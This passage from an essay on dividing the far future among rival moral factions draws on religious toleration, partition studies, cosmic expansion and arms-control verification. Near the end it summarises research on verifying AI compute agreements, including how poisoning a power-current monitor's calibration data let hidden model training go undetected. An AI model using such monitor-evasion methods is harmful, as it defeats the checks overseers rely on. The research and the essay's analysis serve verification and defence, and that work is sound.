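Most people lived with neighbours they thought damned, and they worked out their own arrangements alongside the treaties. Benjamin Kaplan collects many of these in *Divided by Faith* (2007). In the Dutch Republic, which banned Catholic worship, Catholics built churches inside ordinary houses. One in Amsterdam fills the upper floors of a merchant's home. Neighbours knew about the services, and officials often took regular payments not to interfere. Kaplan calls this a fiction of privacy, because everyone could act as if the town still had only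 one religion as long as the building had no tower or bells.

Other dissenters travelled to worship. Before the 1620s, thousands of Protestants who could not worship in Vienna went on Sundays to a Lutheran nobleman's estate at Hernals, just outside the city walls. Germans called this custom *Auslauf*, "walking out", and the Treaty of Osnabrück later made it a right.

The earlier distinction between minding that something exists and minding that one knows about it doesn't fully cover the hidden churches. The Calvinist neighbours knew about the Mass and hated it, but many would tolerate it as long as it had no public place in their town. Some of K's followers might likewise tolerate T's servants as long as no common institution honoured or endorsed the practice. A negotiator could test for this by asking whether the group would accept a settlement that didn't mention servants but reject one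 that expressly permitted them.

Kaplan's cases also show how much depended on discretion. Catholics in the mostly Lutheran city of Donauwörth worshipped under the Augsburg clause on mixed cities, which gave them a right to their ceremonies but did not specify whether they could hold them in the streets. In 1606 a Catholic procession with banners led to a riot, and Bavaria occupied the city the next year.

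### Why the strong put up with the weak

In *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama argue that rulers tolerated religious minorities mainly because the alternatives were worse for the rulers themselves. Medieval and early modern governments were weak, so they relied on the clergy to tell people to obey and enforced the clergy's doctrine in return. They also governed by *identity rules*, which treated people differently according to their religion or group, because it was easier to tax and police a community through its leaders than to deal with each person. Rulers often let a minority stay as long as it was useful, which Johnson and Koyama call *conditional toleration*. They distinguish this from religious freedom, which came only when governments were strong enough to apply the same rules to everybody and no longer needed religion to justify their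 power.

The Polish evidence fits the first half of this theory. Kriegseisen thinks the anti-Protestant laws did less harm than they might have because officials could not enforce court verdicts. Ciesielski adds that Catholic landowners ignored the laws of 1717 when it suited their estates. A technologically advanced civilisation would probably enforce its laws better, so this accidental toleration might disappear. The second half of the theory is more hopeful, but France fits it poorly, since Louis XIV had a much stronger state than Henry IV and used it to persecute.

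In *Toleration in Conflict* (2013), the philosopher Rainer Forst distinguishes several conceptions of toleration, three of which help sort these arrangements by their reasons. Under the *permission* conception, a dominant authority lets a minority live by its own beliefs as long as it accepts its lower position. Nantes is Forst's standard example. Under the *coexistence* conception, groups of similar strength tolerate each other because fighting would be worse for both, as at Augsburg. Under the *respect* conception, people who deeply disagree regard each other as equals and accept that they may not impose rules on others for reasons the others could reasonably reject.

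Coexistence lasts only while the balance of power does. Poland moved from something like coexistence to permission as its Protestant population shrank. If T started with 60% and kept buying territory, K could also go from coexisting with T to depending on T's permission. Respect would be more stable, because T would have a reason to keep its word even when it could get away with breaking it.

However, respect can't settle what T and K disagree about. Forst accepts that toleration has limits, and a practice that denies people equal standing falls outside them. T thinks its servants are free and happy, while K thinks they are slaves. Both could sincerely apply the principle of respect and reach opposite conclusions about whether T's practice deserves toleration.

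### Whether separation prevents further wars

Four settlements from one continent are a small sample. Political scientists have studied a larger one, the partitions that followed civil wars after 1945, but they disagree about what it shows.

Nicholas Sambanis's *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (2000) compared wars that ended in partition with wars that did not, and found that partition did not significantly reduce the chance of another war. Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder's *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (2007) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that splitting a country into independent states made renewed violence less likely than keeping it together or giving one region autonomy.

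Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Sambanis counted places such as Cyprus as partitions, although the two sides there separated without an agreed border. Chapman and Roeder looked only at wars over nationhood and put unrecognised separations in a different category, so their good results are for the recognised ones. In 2009 Sambanis and Jonah Schulhofer-Wohl re-examined the evidence and still concluded that partition works only under very limited conditions. There are a few dozen cases at most, and governments don't choose partition at random, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change the answer.

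*Partitioning to Peace* (2008), by the political scientist Carter Johnson, suggests that leftover minorities explain part of the variation. Partitions that almost completely separated the warring groups did not lead to new wars within five years, while those that left many people on the wrong side did worse. This finding is uncomfortable because complete separation has usually meant expelling people. It is also a reason to take Osnabrück's protections for minorities seriously, since new minorities will appear in every share as people change their minds.

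All these studies measure whether fighting resumes. But K could live at peace with T for a billion years and still score 0.70 instead of 1.00, so a partition that counts as a success in these studies might leave most of K's complaint unresolved.

### Abortion laws that reach into other states

The United States has had a conflict of this kind since June 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Each state could then set its own rules, much as German princes could. About a dozen banned abortion at almost every stage of pregnancy.

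Like the Viennese Protestants, people travelled. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, estimated that about 155,000 people crossed state lines for an abortion in 2024. Some states tried to restrict this travel. In 2023 Idaho made it a crime to help a minor get an abortion without her parents' knowledge, including in a state where abortion is legal. A federal appeals court let most of the law take effect in December 2024. In March 2025 a federal judge ruled that Alabama could not prosecute people for helping residents travel to another state for a legal abortion.

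Abortion pills sent by post have caused a sharper conflict, because nobody has to travel. By 2025 eight states had *shield laws* protecting their doctors who prescribed to patients in states with bans. A Texas court ordered a New York doctor to pay more than $100,000, and Louisiana charged her with a crime. A New York county clerk declined to register the Texas judgment, and the governor refused to extradite her. Since December 2025 a Texas law has let private citizens sue makers and senders of the pills for at least $100,000. In January 2026 California's governor rejected another extradition request from Louisiana. The Constitution requires states to return people who flee from justice, but a doctor who has never been to Louisiana hasn't fled from it. The Supreme Court had not yet decided whether states must cooperate in these disputes.

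Augsburg dealt with this problem directly by forbidding rulers to draw away or protect one another's subjects. Shield laws do roughly what that clause prohibited, and the laws against helping people travel resemble Louis XIV's closed border more than Augsburg's right to leave. The American states never negotiated terms on any of this. They also share a market, a postal service and a federal government, so each side can hope to impose its rule on the whole country by winning national elections or court cases. T and K would have the same temptation as long as a common authority could overrule them both.

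The dispute shows that people's view of an exit right depends on whom they consider the victim. Supporters of abortion rights think travel relieves the person whom the ban harms. Opponents consider the unborn child the victim and see every successful trip as another death, in which the child had no say.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists read the same Bible, expected to reunite one day, and could swear oaths before a God they all feared. They were much less generous to people whose beliefs differed more from their own. All three persecuted Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism, and no imperial peace included them. T and S don't even share a belief that happiness is worth creating, and they can hardly postpone the question until a shared authority settles it, as the churches could by waiting for a general council.

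The parties at Westphalia had also lived through thirty years of war, so they knew what would happen if they failed to agree. Some had rejected milder terms earlier, when they expected to win. Negotiators dividing the future might meet before anyone has fought over it, so they would have to imagine what failure would lead to, but they would at least have fewer grudges. They could also fix the terms before anyone knows which view will be strongest, which the princes could not do.

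The most serious difference is that the right to leave, the best protection the religious settlements gave to individuals, would not help some of the victims. It only helps a person who can recognise the harm, wants to escape and is able to move. T's willing servants want no other life, and a suffering subroutine, a process that feels pain inside a larger computation, has no way to leave. Even in the sixteenth century the right did little for children, whose neighbours believed their parents were raising them for hell.

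American slavery is a closer parallel to K's complaint. In 1820 the Missouri Compromise drew a line across the western territories and banned slavery north of it, except in Missouri. Enslaved people had no right to leave. The Constitution required the return of those who escaped, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made officials and ordinary citizens in free states help catch them. Northerners who might have tolerated slavery at a distance now had to take part in it. Congress repealed the ban in 1854, and the country was at war by 1861.

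K should therefore reject any term that would ever require it to send anyone back. T would lose little by accepting a right of asylum in K's share while T's servants were content, and the right would become valuable if any of them changed their minds. But it would not help a mind built to be incapable of wanting to leave, and a plain right of exit would give T a reason to build such minds.

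## Separating territories in an expanding universe

A right of asylum in K's share helps T's servants only while they can still get there. Under the standard theory of cosmology, they will eventually be unable to, because the expansion of space will carry groups of galaxies too far apart for anything to cross between them. From then on K will have nothing to fear from T, but it will also have no way to make T keep a promise.

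### How far anyone can travel

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Cosmologists call the unknown cause *dark energy*. In the standard theory its density never changes, and distances between widely separated galaxies eventually double every 12 billion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares galaxies to marks on a stretching rubber band. Planets, galaxies and small groups of galaxies don't themselves expand, because gravity holds them together.

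Light heading for a distant galaxy has to cross space that keeps expanding in front of it. If the galaxy is far enough away, the light never arrives, and neither can anything else, because nothing travels faster than light. Ord puts the limit at 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe, and about three more pass out of reach every year. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could get only a tenth as far, so it could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million.

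A round trip has a shorter limit. Travellers who go further than 8.2 billion light years can never return or even send word home, and only about 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies are closer than that. So people on Earth could never learn whether settlers in nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies had kept to an agreement. The settlers' nearer neighbours could learn it for a while. Ord's figures imply these deadlines for one galaxy to send another a signal that arrives:

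| Distance between them today | Time left to send a signal |
|---|---|
| 8.2 billion light years | about 12 billion years |
| 1 billion light years | about 50 billion years |
| 100 million light years | about 90 billion years |
| 10 million light years | about 130 billion years |

The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a set of 55 galaxies that gravity holds together. The nearest large cluster, Virgo, is about 50 million light years away, and its gravity is currently pulling the Local Group towards it. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure in a Universe*, simulated whether we will fall in. They found that the expansion of the universe will prevent this, and that Virgo will pass out of our reach about 88 billion years from now. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, calculated that Virgo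 has only about a hundredth of the mass it would need to hold us.

Busha and colleagues give later dates, partly because they assume a larger horizon. They calculate that Virgo will be isolated in 118 billion years and the Local Group in about 160 billion. Ord estimates about 150 billion for the Local Group. The smallest stars will burn for roughly a hundred times longer than that, so these regions would be isolated for most of the time in which anyone could live by starlight.

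### If dark energy is weakening

All these dates assume that dark energy stays constant, but recent measurements have cast doubt on that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping tens of millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined three years of its data with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. A model in which dark energy changes over time fitted the data better than one in which it is constant, with a significance of 3.1 standard deviations. Physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery. Adding distances to supernovas (exploding stars) gave a significance of 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2, depending on the supernova catalogue used, according to *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026).

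Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether dark energy is constant or changing. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result in July shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. In September, Lea's *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (2026) described a new catalogue that favours change. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of another project, the Dark Energy Survey, don't quite fit the standard theory either.

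Cosmologists disagree about the DESI result. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, who is "very convinced" by it, and George Efstathiou, who isn't. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but Efstathiou is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted its data than those odds would imply for the team's own claim.

A settlement depends more on whether the universe's expansion will keep accelerating than on whether dark energy is changing. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that as long as *w* stays between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are within reach. If *w* settles between −1/3 and 0, there is no limit on the number of galaxies within reach.

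DESI's researchers fit their data with *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), where *a* is the scale of the universe relative to today. They find *w*₀ above −1 and *w*ₐ below 0, so *w* rises as space grows. If *w*₀ were −0.8 and *w*ₐ were −0.6, for example, *w* would pass −1/3 once distances had grown by 78%, in roughly 10 billion years. But the formula summarises past expansion and isn't reliable that far ahead.

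If the acceleration stopped for good, clusters would still move apart. *The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure* (2007) finds that a universe with too little matter to stop expanding develops much the same pattern of clusters with or without constant dark energy, though the physical distances differ. But messages and fast ships could always catch up eventually, so T and K might never lose contact. K could keep enforcing its terms and would have to keep guarding its borders. Schilling mentions a remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses, which would push every territory back together. A settlement that relies on distance to keep the peace would fail in either case.

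### What isolation removes

If the standard theory is right and the territories do lose contact, this has very different effects on the reasons for objecting distinguished in an earlier section.

| Why a group minds what others do | After contact ends |
|---|---|
| It fears invasion | The reason disappears |
| It fears extortion | Nobody can deliver a threat or collect a payment |
| It hates being outdone | It gets no more news to compare itself with |
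| It hates hearing about the practice | News stops, but people remember what they knew |
| It feels responsible for having permitted the practice | Nothing changes |
| It minds that the practice happens, or that victims suffer | Nothing changes |
| It judges the world by its average or its inequality | Nothing changes |

S's −0.60 and K's loss of 0.30 both depend on what T does, so distance improves neither. Telic egalitarians likewise object to inequality between the halves of Parfit's divided world, even though the halves never meet. A plain division with enough distance therefore suits parties that mainly fear or compete with each other. It doesn't help in the harder case, where the parties condemn each other.

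Isolation also makes their position worse, because it ends enforcement. Suppose K has given T 15 points of territory to end its practice. Once contact is lost, T can resume the practice without K ever finding out. As Ord describes it, when T's galaxies approached the limit, events there would seem to K to slow down, and their light would fade and redden, but K would never see anything that happened after the last moment of contact. If T kept its promise until then, K would only ever see T keeping it.

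Most of the conduct that K cares about might come after isolation. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information falls as the universe cools. By Ord's figures, a unit of energy could support about 6,000 times as much computing at the time of isolation as it can today, and about a billion times more than that some 350 billion years later. So if T's servants are digital, T could use 99% of its energy before isolation and do more than 99.999% of its computing afterwards.

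This is an upper limit, since hardware may not work at such temperatures. Ord also notes that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel have questioned the strategy of waiting for the universe to cool. But a K whose loss grows with the number of servants can't dismiss the possibility, because it might have given something up for an abolition that covered almost none of the servants who would ever live.

### Drawing the boundaries

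Some boundaries would not last even while the territories were in contact. In Forethought's Milky Way example, the common-sense group gets the Milky Way and the total utilitarians get other galaxies, including Andromeda. Nagamine and Loeb expect Andromeda to merge with the Milky Way within about 14 billion years, which would mix the two groups' stars. Giving the common-sense group the whole Local Group would avoid this, and the utilitarians would lose 54 galaxies out of 20 billion. In general, each gravitationally bound group of galaxies should go to one party unless the parties mean to share it.

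The parties could also divide time. In an appendix to *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo considers giving the first million years everywhere to mundane values and all later years to exotic ones. Nardo prefers to divide space, because dividing time requires a handover. The descendants alive at that point would lose control to successors who planned to turn them into something else. People who care about their descendants would be unlikely to agree to that, even if a million years of ordinary life seemed like enough.

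Tomasik suggests a third layout, in which each galaxy could contain the different factions in proportion to their power, so that each faction would be strong enough to keep the others in check. The factions could then settle most of their disputes locally, as if no other galaxy existed. Tomasik proposed this to address the problem of inspection (covered in the next section). It also addresses the problem of isolation, because members of K's and T's factions in the same bound group never lose contact with each other.

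| | Separate regions | Factions mixed in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Friction during contact | Mostly along the borders | Everywhere |
| Enforcement after isolation | None from outside | By the local factions |
| K's position | A majority at home | Outnumbered three to one everywhere |

Whether K should want to live near T depends on the terms of the settlement. Under a plain division, K has no terms to enforce, so it might as well live far away. If K has traded for a ban on T's practice, it needs people nearby to uphold the ban. Keeping them there would bring back the fears and daily irritations that separation removes. It would also create the kind of leftover minorities that were associated with new wars in Carter Johnson's study of partitions.

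Mixing the factions would also create more places where T's faction could overpower K's and restore the practice. If the Local Group is typical, 20 billion galaxies make up about 360 million bound groups. If each group had a one-in-a-million chance of such a relapse, about 360 would relapse. K would lose very little if its loss grows with quantity, but it would be back at 0 if a single instance is enough for it to lose everything. The failures also might not be independent, since T has the larger faction in every group and might find the same way to win in many of them.

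Mixing would be awkward for S for a different reason. S leaves its share empty, so it has nobody there to watch the neighbours. To enforce a limit on suffering, it would have to station guards in all 360 million groups and build them so that they don't suffer.

### Agreeing before the first probes leave

Parties spread across many galaxies could renegotiate only very slowly. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a region 110 million light years across that includes the Local Group. Delegates would travel by radio as digital minds, taking up to 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to return, so each round of negotiation would last up to 110 million years. Tomasik assumes a trillion years before dark energy separates the delegates' homes, enough for about 10,000 rounds, but warns that expansion would reduce the number.

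The expansion of the universe would greatly reduce the number of rounds a congress could hold. On Ord's figures, light can cover only another 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances, however long it travels. Each round uses up 110 million of those light years, so only about 150 rounds are possible. The later rounds would take far longer than 110 million years each because the gaps would widen. Delegations could set out before the previous ones had returned to fit in more meetings, but the delegates would know less about what the others had decided. A congress for the Milky Way alone would need only about 100,000 years per round and would not face the same deadline.

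Tomasik thinks the future would be easiest to divide before anyone launches *von Neumann probes*, machines that travel to other stars and build copies of themselves. The parties could assign regions in advance, or agree on a single compromise design for every probe to carry. With a single design, no party could gain an advantage by settling more than its share, because extra settlements would serve everyone's values equally.

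They could afford to take their time. Ord estimates what humanity would lose by setting out late:

| Delay | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

A linear view like T would lose only a five-thousandth of its value if talks lasted a million years, which would also be enough time to learn much more about dark energy. The main reason to hurry would be that rivals might leave first.

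An agreement made at the start has to hold even as the settlers change. Tomasik doubts that complex minds can preserve their goals while learning for billions of years, and expects beliefs and values to diverge between galaxies that don't communicate. Ord raises the same worry about any civilisation on this scale, and adds that it isn't clear whether such changes would usually be for better or worse.

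If values drift in separate regions, K's own share could gradually take up the practice K condemns, and nobody outside could object. In mixed groups the local factions would drift too, and might eventually agree to drop a term that none of them still cared about. That would be a reasonable way for an agreement to end if the new values came from honest reflection, but it would be little comfort to the people who made concessions to get the term, or to servants who had relied on it.

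### Keeping people from knowing

Until the universe's expansion cuts off communication between territories, the parties could try to block information themselves. Nardo calls the barriers to information between levels *firewalls*. They are supposed to preserve the feel of ordinary life, since people who want a recognisably human world may not want it to feel like science fiction. They would also protect people's sense that ordinary things matter, which could be hard to maintain next to projects the size of a galaxy. And they would stop the outer levels from interfering, whether by offering trades, making arguments or just letting others know they exist.

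Nardo concedes that this seems unjust. People on the inner levels would live worse lives by most standards of welfare, for the sake of values such as tradition, without knowing that better lives were available. The proposed remedy is to "uplift" people when they die, moving them to a higher level if they would endorse this on reflection. Someone who believed that death should be final would stay dead. Another version is to copy people while they are alive, so that one copy stays and another leaves.

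The remedy leaves much of the injustice in place. Someone outside the firewall has to decide what each person inside would endorse, and the people inside can't check the decision or appeal it. They would also still make sacrifices, such as spending years caring for a dying parent, based on a false picture of their situation. The founders could consent to forgetting what lay outside, but their children couldn't. I expect many people with common-sense moral views would reject this kind of deception even when it protects the way of life they want.

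Firewalls also work against other protections. T's servants can't seek asylum in a share they have never heard of, and a term guaranteeing them information about other ways to live would conflict with a firewall. If K's members didn't want news about T, they could instead choose not to receive it and leave the records open to anyone who asked. That would protect most people's peace of mind without requiring anybody to lie to them, though it wouldn't protect people whose neighbours kept looking things up.

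### Weapons and accidents that cross borders

While the territories are in contact, one party might take another's. Nardo treats the balance between attack and defence as one factor in whether a division lasts. If defence is much easier, each party can fortify its region and stay there, but if attack is easier, a party that begins to want its neighbour's stars can seize them.

Distance gives the defender several advantages. An attacker has to carry everything across millions of light years, while the defender can draw on whole stars. A fast ship also takes a great deal of energy to launch, and it risks being destroyed by specks of dust, which hit harder the faster it goes. It must slow down at its destination to capture anything, and Ord points out that carrying fuel for this makes the ship much larger. The expansion of space can slow a coasting ship without fuel, but relying on this reduces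 its range by up to half.

A faster attacker gives its target less warning, because the target can't see the launch until the light from it arrives. Ord notes that an alien civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would reach us soon after we first saw it. For ships crossing 50 million light years, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, the warning would be about 5.6 million years at 90% of the speed of light, 500,000 years at 99% and 50,000 years at 99.9%. Even 50,000 years is a long time to prepare, if the defenders notice the launch at all. Self-replicating probes are harder to defend against, since one that gets through can build an army out of local material.

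Territory may also be easier to defend against conquest than against destruction. A party that wants its neighbour's resources has to arrive intact and leave them usable, which is harder at high speed. A party that only wants to destroy something needn't slow down, and a faster collision does more damage. Views that condemn a practice don't need to hold the territory where it occurs. K would gain 0.30 if T's servants' homes ceased to exist, provided K's view permitted the attack. T might therefore be in more danger from a small neighbour that condemns its practices than from a large one that wants its resources.

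The most extreme spillover would be vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form somewhere and spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* suggests that this could happen naturally within 20 billion years, but says the prediction may reflect physicists' limited understanding. It also says that the bubble would kill people too quickly for them to feel pain. Nobody knows whether a civilisation could cause such a bubble, by accident or on purpose.

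Even followers of a self-contained view have to care about this one, because the bubble would destroy their own share. Followers of T and K would want to ban any experiment that might cause it, in every share and before anyone leaves. They couldn't assume that S's scale gave its followers the same reason, since it gives an empty universe the highest score, though S's followers might have other moral reasons never to cause a bubble. Isolation would help, because even a bubble moving at the speed of light can't catch galaxies that have passed out of reach. A bubble that started on Earth today could eventually destroy all 20 billion reachable galaxies, while one that started 50 billion years from now could destroy only about 4 million.

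## Checking what happens inside other territories

While the territories remain in contact, K can find out whether T has kept a promise, but only by looking inside T's share. In the deal where K gave up 15 points, if T takes the points and secretly keeps the practice, T scores 0.887 instead of 0.799. K scores 0.55 instead of 1.00, which is worse than the 0.70 it would have had with no deals. So K has good reason not to sign unless it can check.

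T may have honest reasons to keep inspectors out. Inspectors could learn how its defences work, or read the records of people who have done nothing wrong. Some communities would think inspection wrong in itself. A religious order might admit no outsiders, and people behind one of Nardo's firewalls would discover from an inspector's visit that there is a world outside.

### What inspectors would have to see

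How much inspectors intrude depends on the term they are checking.

| Term | What inspectors must find out | Where they must look |
|---|---|---|
| A population cap | How many beings exist whose welfare counts | Everywhere, but only to count |
| No willing servants | Who obeys whom, and who chose the servants' desires | Homes, workplaces and design records |
| No suffering above a limit | How each being feels | Inside minds |

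Counting people reveals the least about each of them, since a census-taker needn't know what anyone does or believes. But the count has to be complete, and an owner could hide digital people by pausing them on census day. An averagist who averages over everyone who ever lives would also need a record of every birth.

A ban on servants requires more intrusive checks because a contented servant can look exactly like a contented employee. To K, the difference is that somebody designed the servant to want the work, so inspectors would have to read T's records of how it makes new minds, which may be its most valuable secret. To enforce a limit on suffering, they would have to monitor the minds of the beings it protects, who might object more strongly than T's leaders do.

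### How far random inspections go

Nobody can watch billions of galaxies all the time, so inspectors would have to visit a random sample of sites. If a fraction *p* of sites break the rule, the chance that *n* random inspections find no violation is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1% of sites in violation and 300 inspections, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The total number of sites hardly matters, so at that violation rate 300 inspections work as well for a billion sites as for a million.

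However, 300 clean inspections show only that the violation rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean violations in nearly 120 million of T's original 12 billion galaxies. Lower rates are much harder to detect.

| Sites in violation | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 3% | about 29,500 |
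| 1 | 0.03% | 950,000 |

The last row applies to a K that loses everything from a single instance and so would have to inspect nearly every site. S has a similar problem if suffering is concentrated. Suppose one site in a million contains a million times as much suffering as an ordinary site. That site then contains half of all the suffering, and 300 inspections will almost certainly miss it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, plans its inspections around the harm it wants to prevent rather than a percentage of sites. According to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the agency calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item if enough items are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly what a bomb needs. If two defective items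 out of 1,000 would supply that much, inspectors need to check about 776 for a 95% chance of catching the diversion. T and S could use the same method only if they first agreed on how much suffering is significant.

The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the 95% in the first row falls to 78%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify rules on AI, notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. T could therefore resume a practice as soon as the inspectors left.

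### Sites missing from the list

Inspectors can randomly sample only the sites they know about. If T keeps its servants in places it never declared, inspectors won't find them even if they visit every declared site.

Researchers on international AI agreements have studied this problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, distinguish between checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking for undeclared uses. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), an agreement would probably cover the large clusters of chips, while violators might run small secret data centres. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could hide such centres under the sea, and whether heat, sound or visible signs would give them away.

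Accounting for energy could narrow the gap. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which secure chips re-run some of the declared work, while power meters help check that the declared work adds up to the total. Because computing gives off heat, K could do something similar from a distance by comparing the energy use T declares with the heat K observes from T's galaxies. Unexplained excess heat would suggest hidden sites, although matching totals wouldn't reveal how T used the energy.

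Inspectors with access to the hardware can learn more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single AI chip. The operator had declared that the chip would only run a finished model or sit idle. A program learned the current patterns of these declared activities, without seeing any examples of training. It then detected all 188 episodes when the chip secretly trained a model between declared tasks, typically within three seconds.

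The monitoring program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Sabotage is a worse problem. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of calibration recordings could stop the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. The sabotaged monitor raised no alarm on permitted work and still caught training that ran openly, so a simple test wouldn't have exposed the sabotage.

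Another approach is to monitor the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that computes a short fingerprint of all this data. Inspectors keep only the fingerprints. Later they pick some at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. By the sampling formula, if 0.1% of records were misreported, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it.

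Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the building. That may be enough for many AI agreements, because a model that can never leave the building is of limited use. But it wouldn't satisfy S, because a mind can suffer inside a computer without sending anything out.

Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, which requires no new technology. How well this works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. T's followers approve of the practice and its servants are content, so K shouldn't expect many informants.

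### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Diplomats have already negotiated rules for letting suspicious outsiders into secret places. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out a procedure called *managed access*:

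1. The accusing state identifies the site and the suspected violation. The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. Neither state's nationals may serve on the team.
2. When the inspectors arrive at the site, they start recording the vehicles that leave.
3. The inspectors and the host negotiate what the team will see. The host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present, or let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings instead of opening them all.
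4. The host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered is innocent, for instance by lifting part of a shroud.

The inspectors must also start with the least intrusive methods and discard irrelevant material. These rules would suit a ban on servants better than a limit on suffering. The host can delay access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, so even with the shortest permitted notice, it can have five days' warning. Chemical weapons leave traces that last longer than that, but T could delete a simulated mind in seconds.

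No state is publicly known to have ever demanded one of these inspections. The possibility of an inspection may deter violations, or states may find a formal accusation too damaging to relations. K, with 5% of the resources, might be similarly reluctant to accuse a neighbour with 90%.

### Comparing warheads without looking at them

Even managed access lets inspectors see something, which is a serious problem with nuclear warheads because an inspector must confirm that a warhead is real without learning how to build one. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty as one reason past American–Russian treaties concentrated on missiles and bombers. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

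Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* proposes a solution from cryptography. A *zero-knowledge protocol* lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that both hold the same number without telling him the number.

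1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that each pair matches.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, so were the bags, but he can't tell how many marbles came from the bags and how many were already there.

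If Alice rigs one pair, she goes undetected only if Bob leaves that pair until last, which has a one in ten chance.

Inspecting warheads this way uses neutrons instead of marbles. A warhead blocks a beam of neutrons in a pattern that depends on its shape and materials. Before the inspection, the host loads the detectors with the reverse of that pattern, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. The inspector sees a uniform result and learns nothing about the design. The objects tested include a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, and the inspector decides at random which detectors go with which object. A host who prepares special detectors for a fake risks having them paired with the wrong object.

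In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried this with blocks of steel and aluminium. The matching object gave the expected flat result. Three of the four fakes stood out clearly, and the fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a weaker signal. The researchers calculate that with ten objects and a test that misses a mismatch 10% of the time, a cheating host would have a 19% chance of getting through one round. A second independent round would cut this to about 4%.

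Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which does weapons research for the US government, reviewed the original proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the test proves only that objects are alike. Without a trustworthy reference warhead, all the objects could be empty containers. A failed test also reveals part of the pattern in the detectors, so even accidentally misaligning an object could leak secrets.

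Later researchers have worked on the equipment. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaging system that accepted a matching object and rejected a different one. Kowitt and colleagues built a neutron counter from about 500 simple electrical parts. Inspectors can X-ray these parts or take them apart, but nobody can yet rule out hidden circuits among the millions of tiny components in a digital chip.

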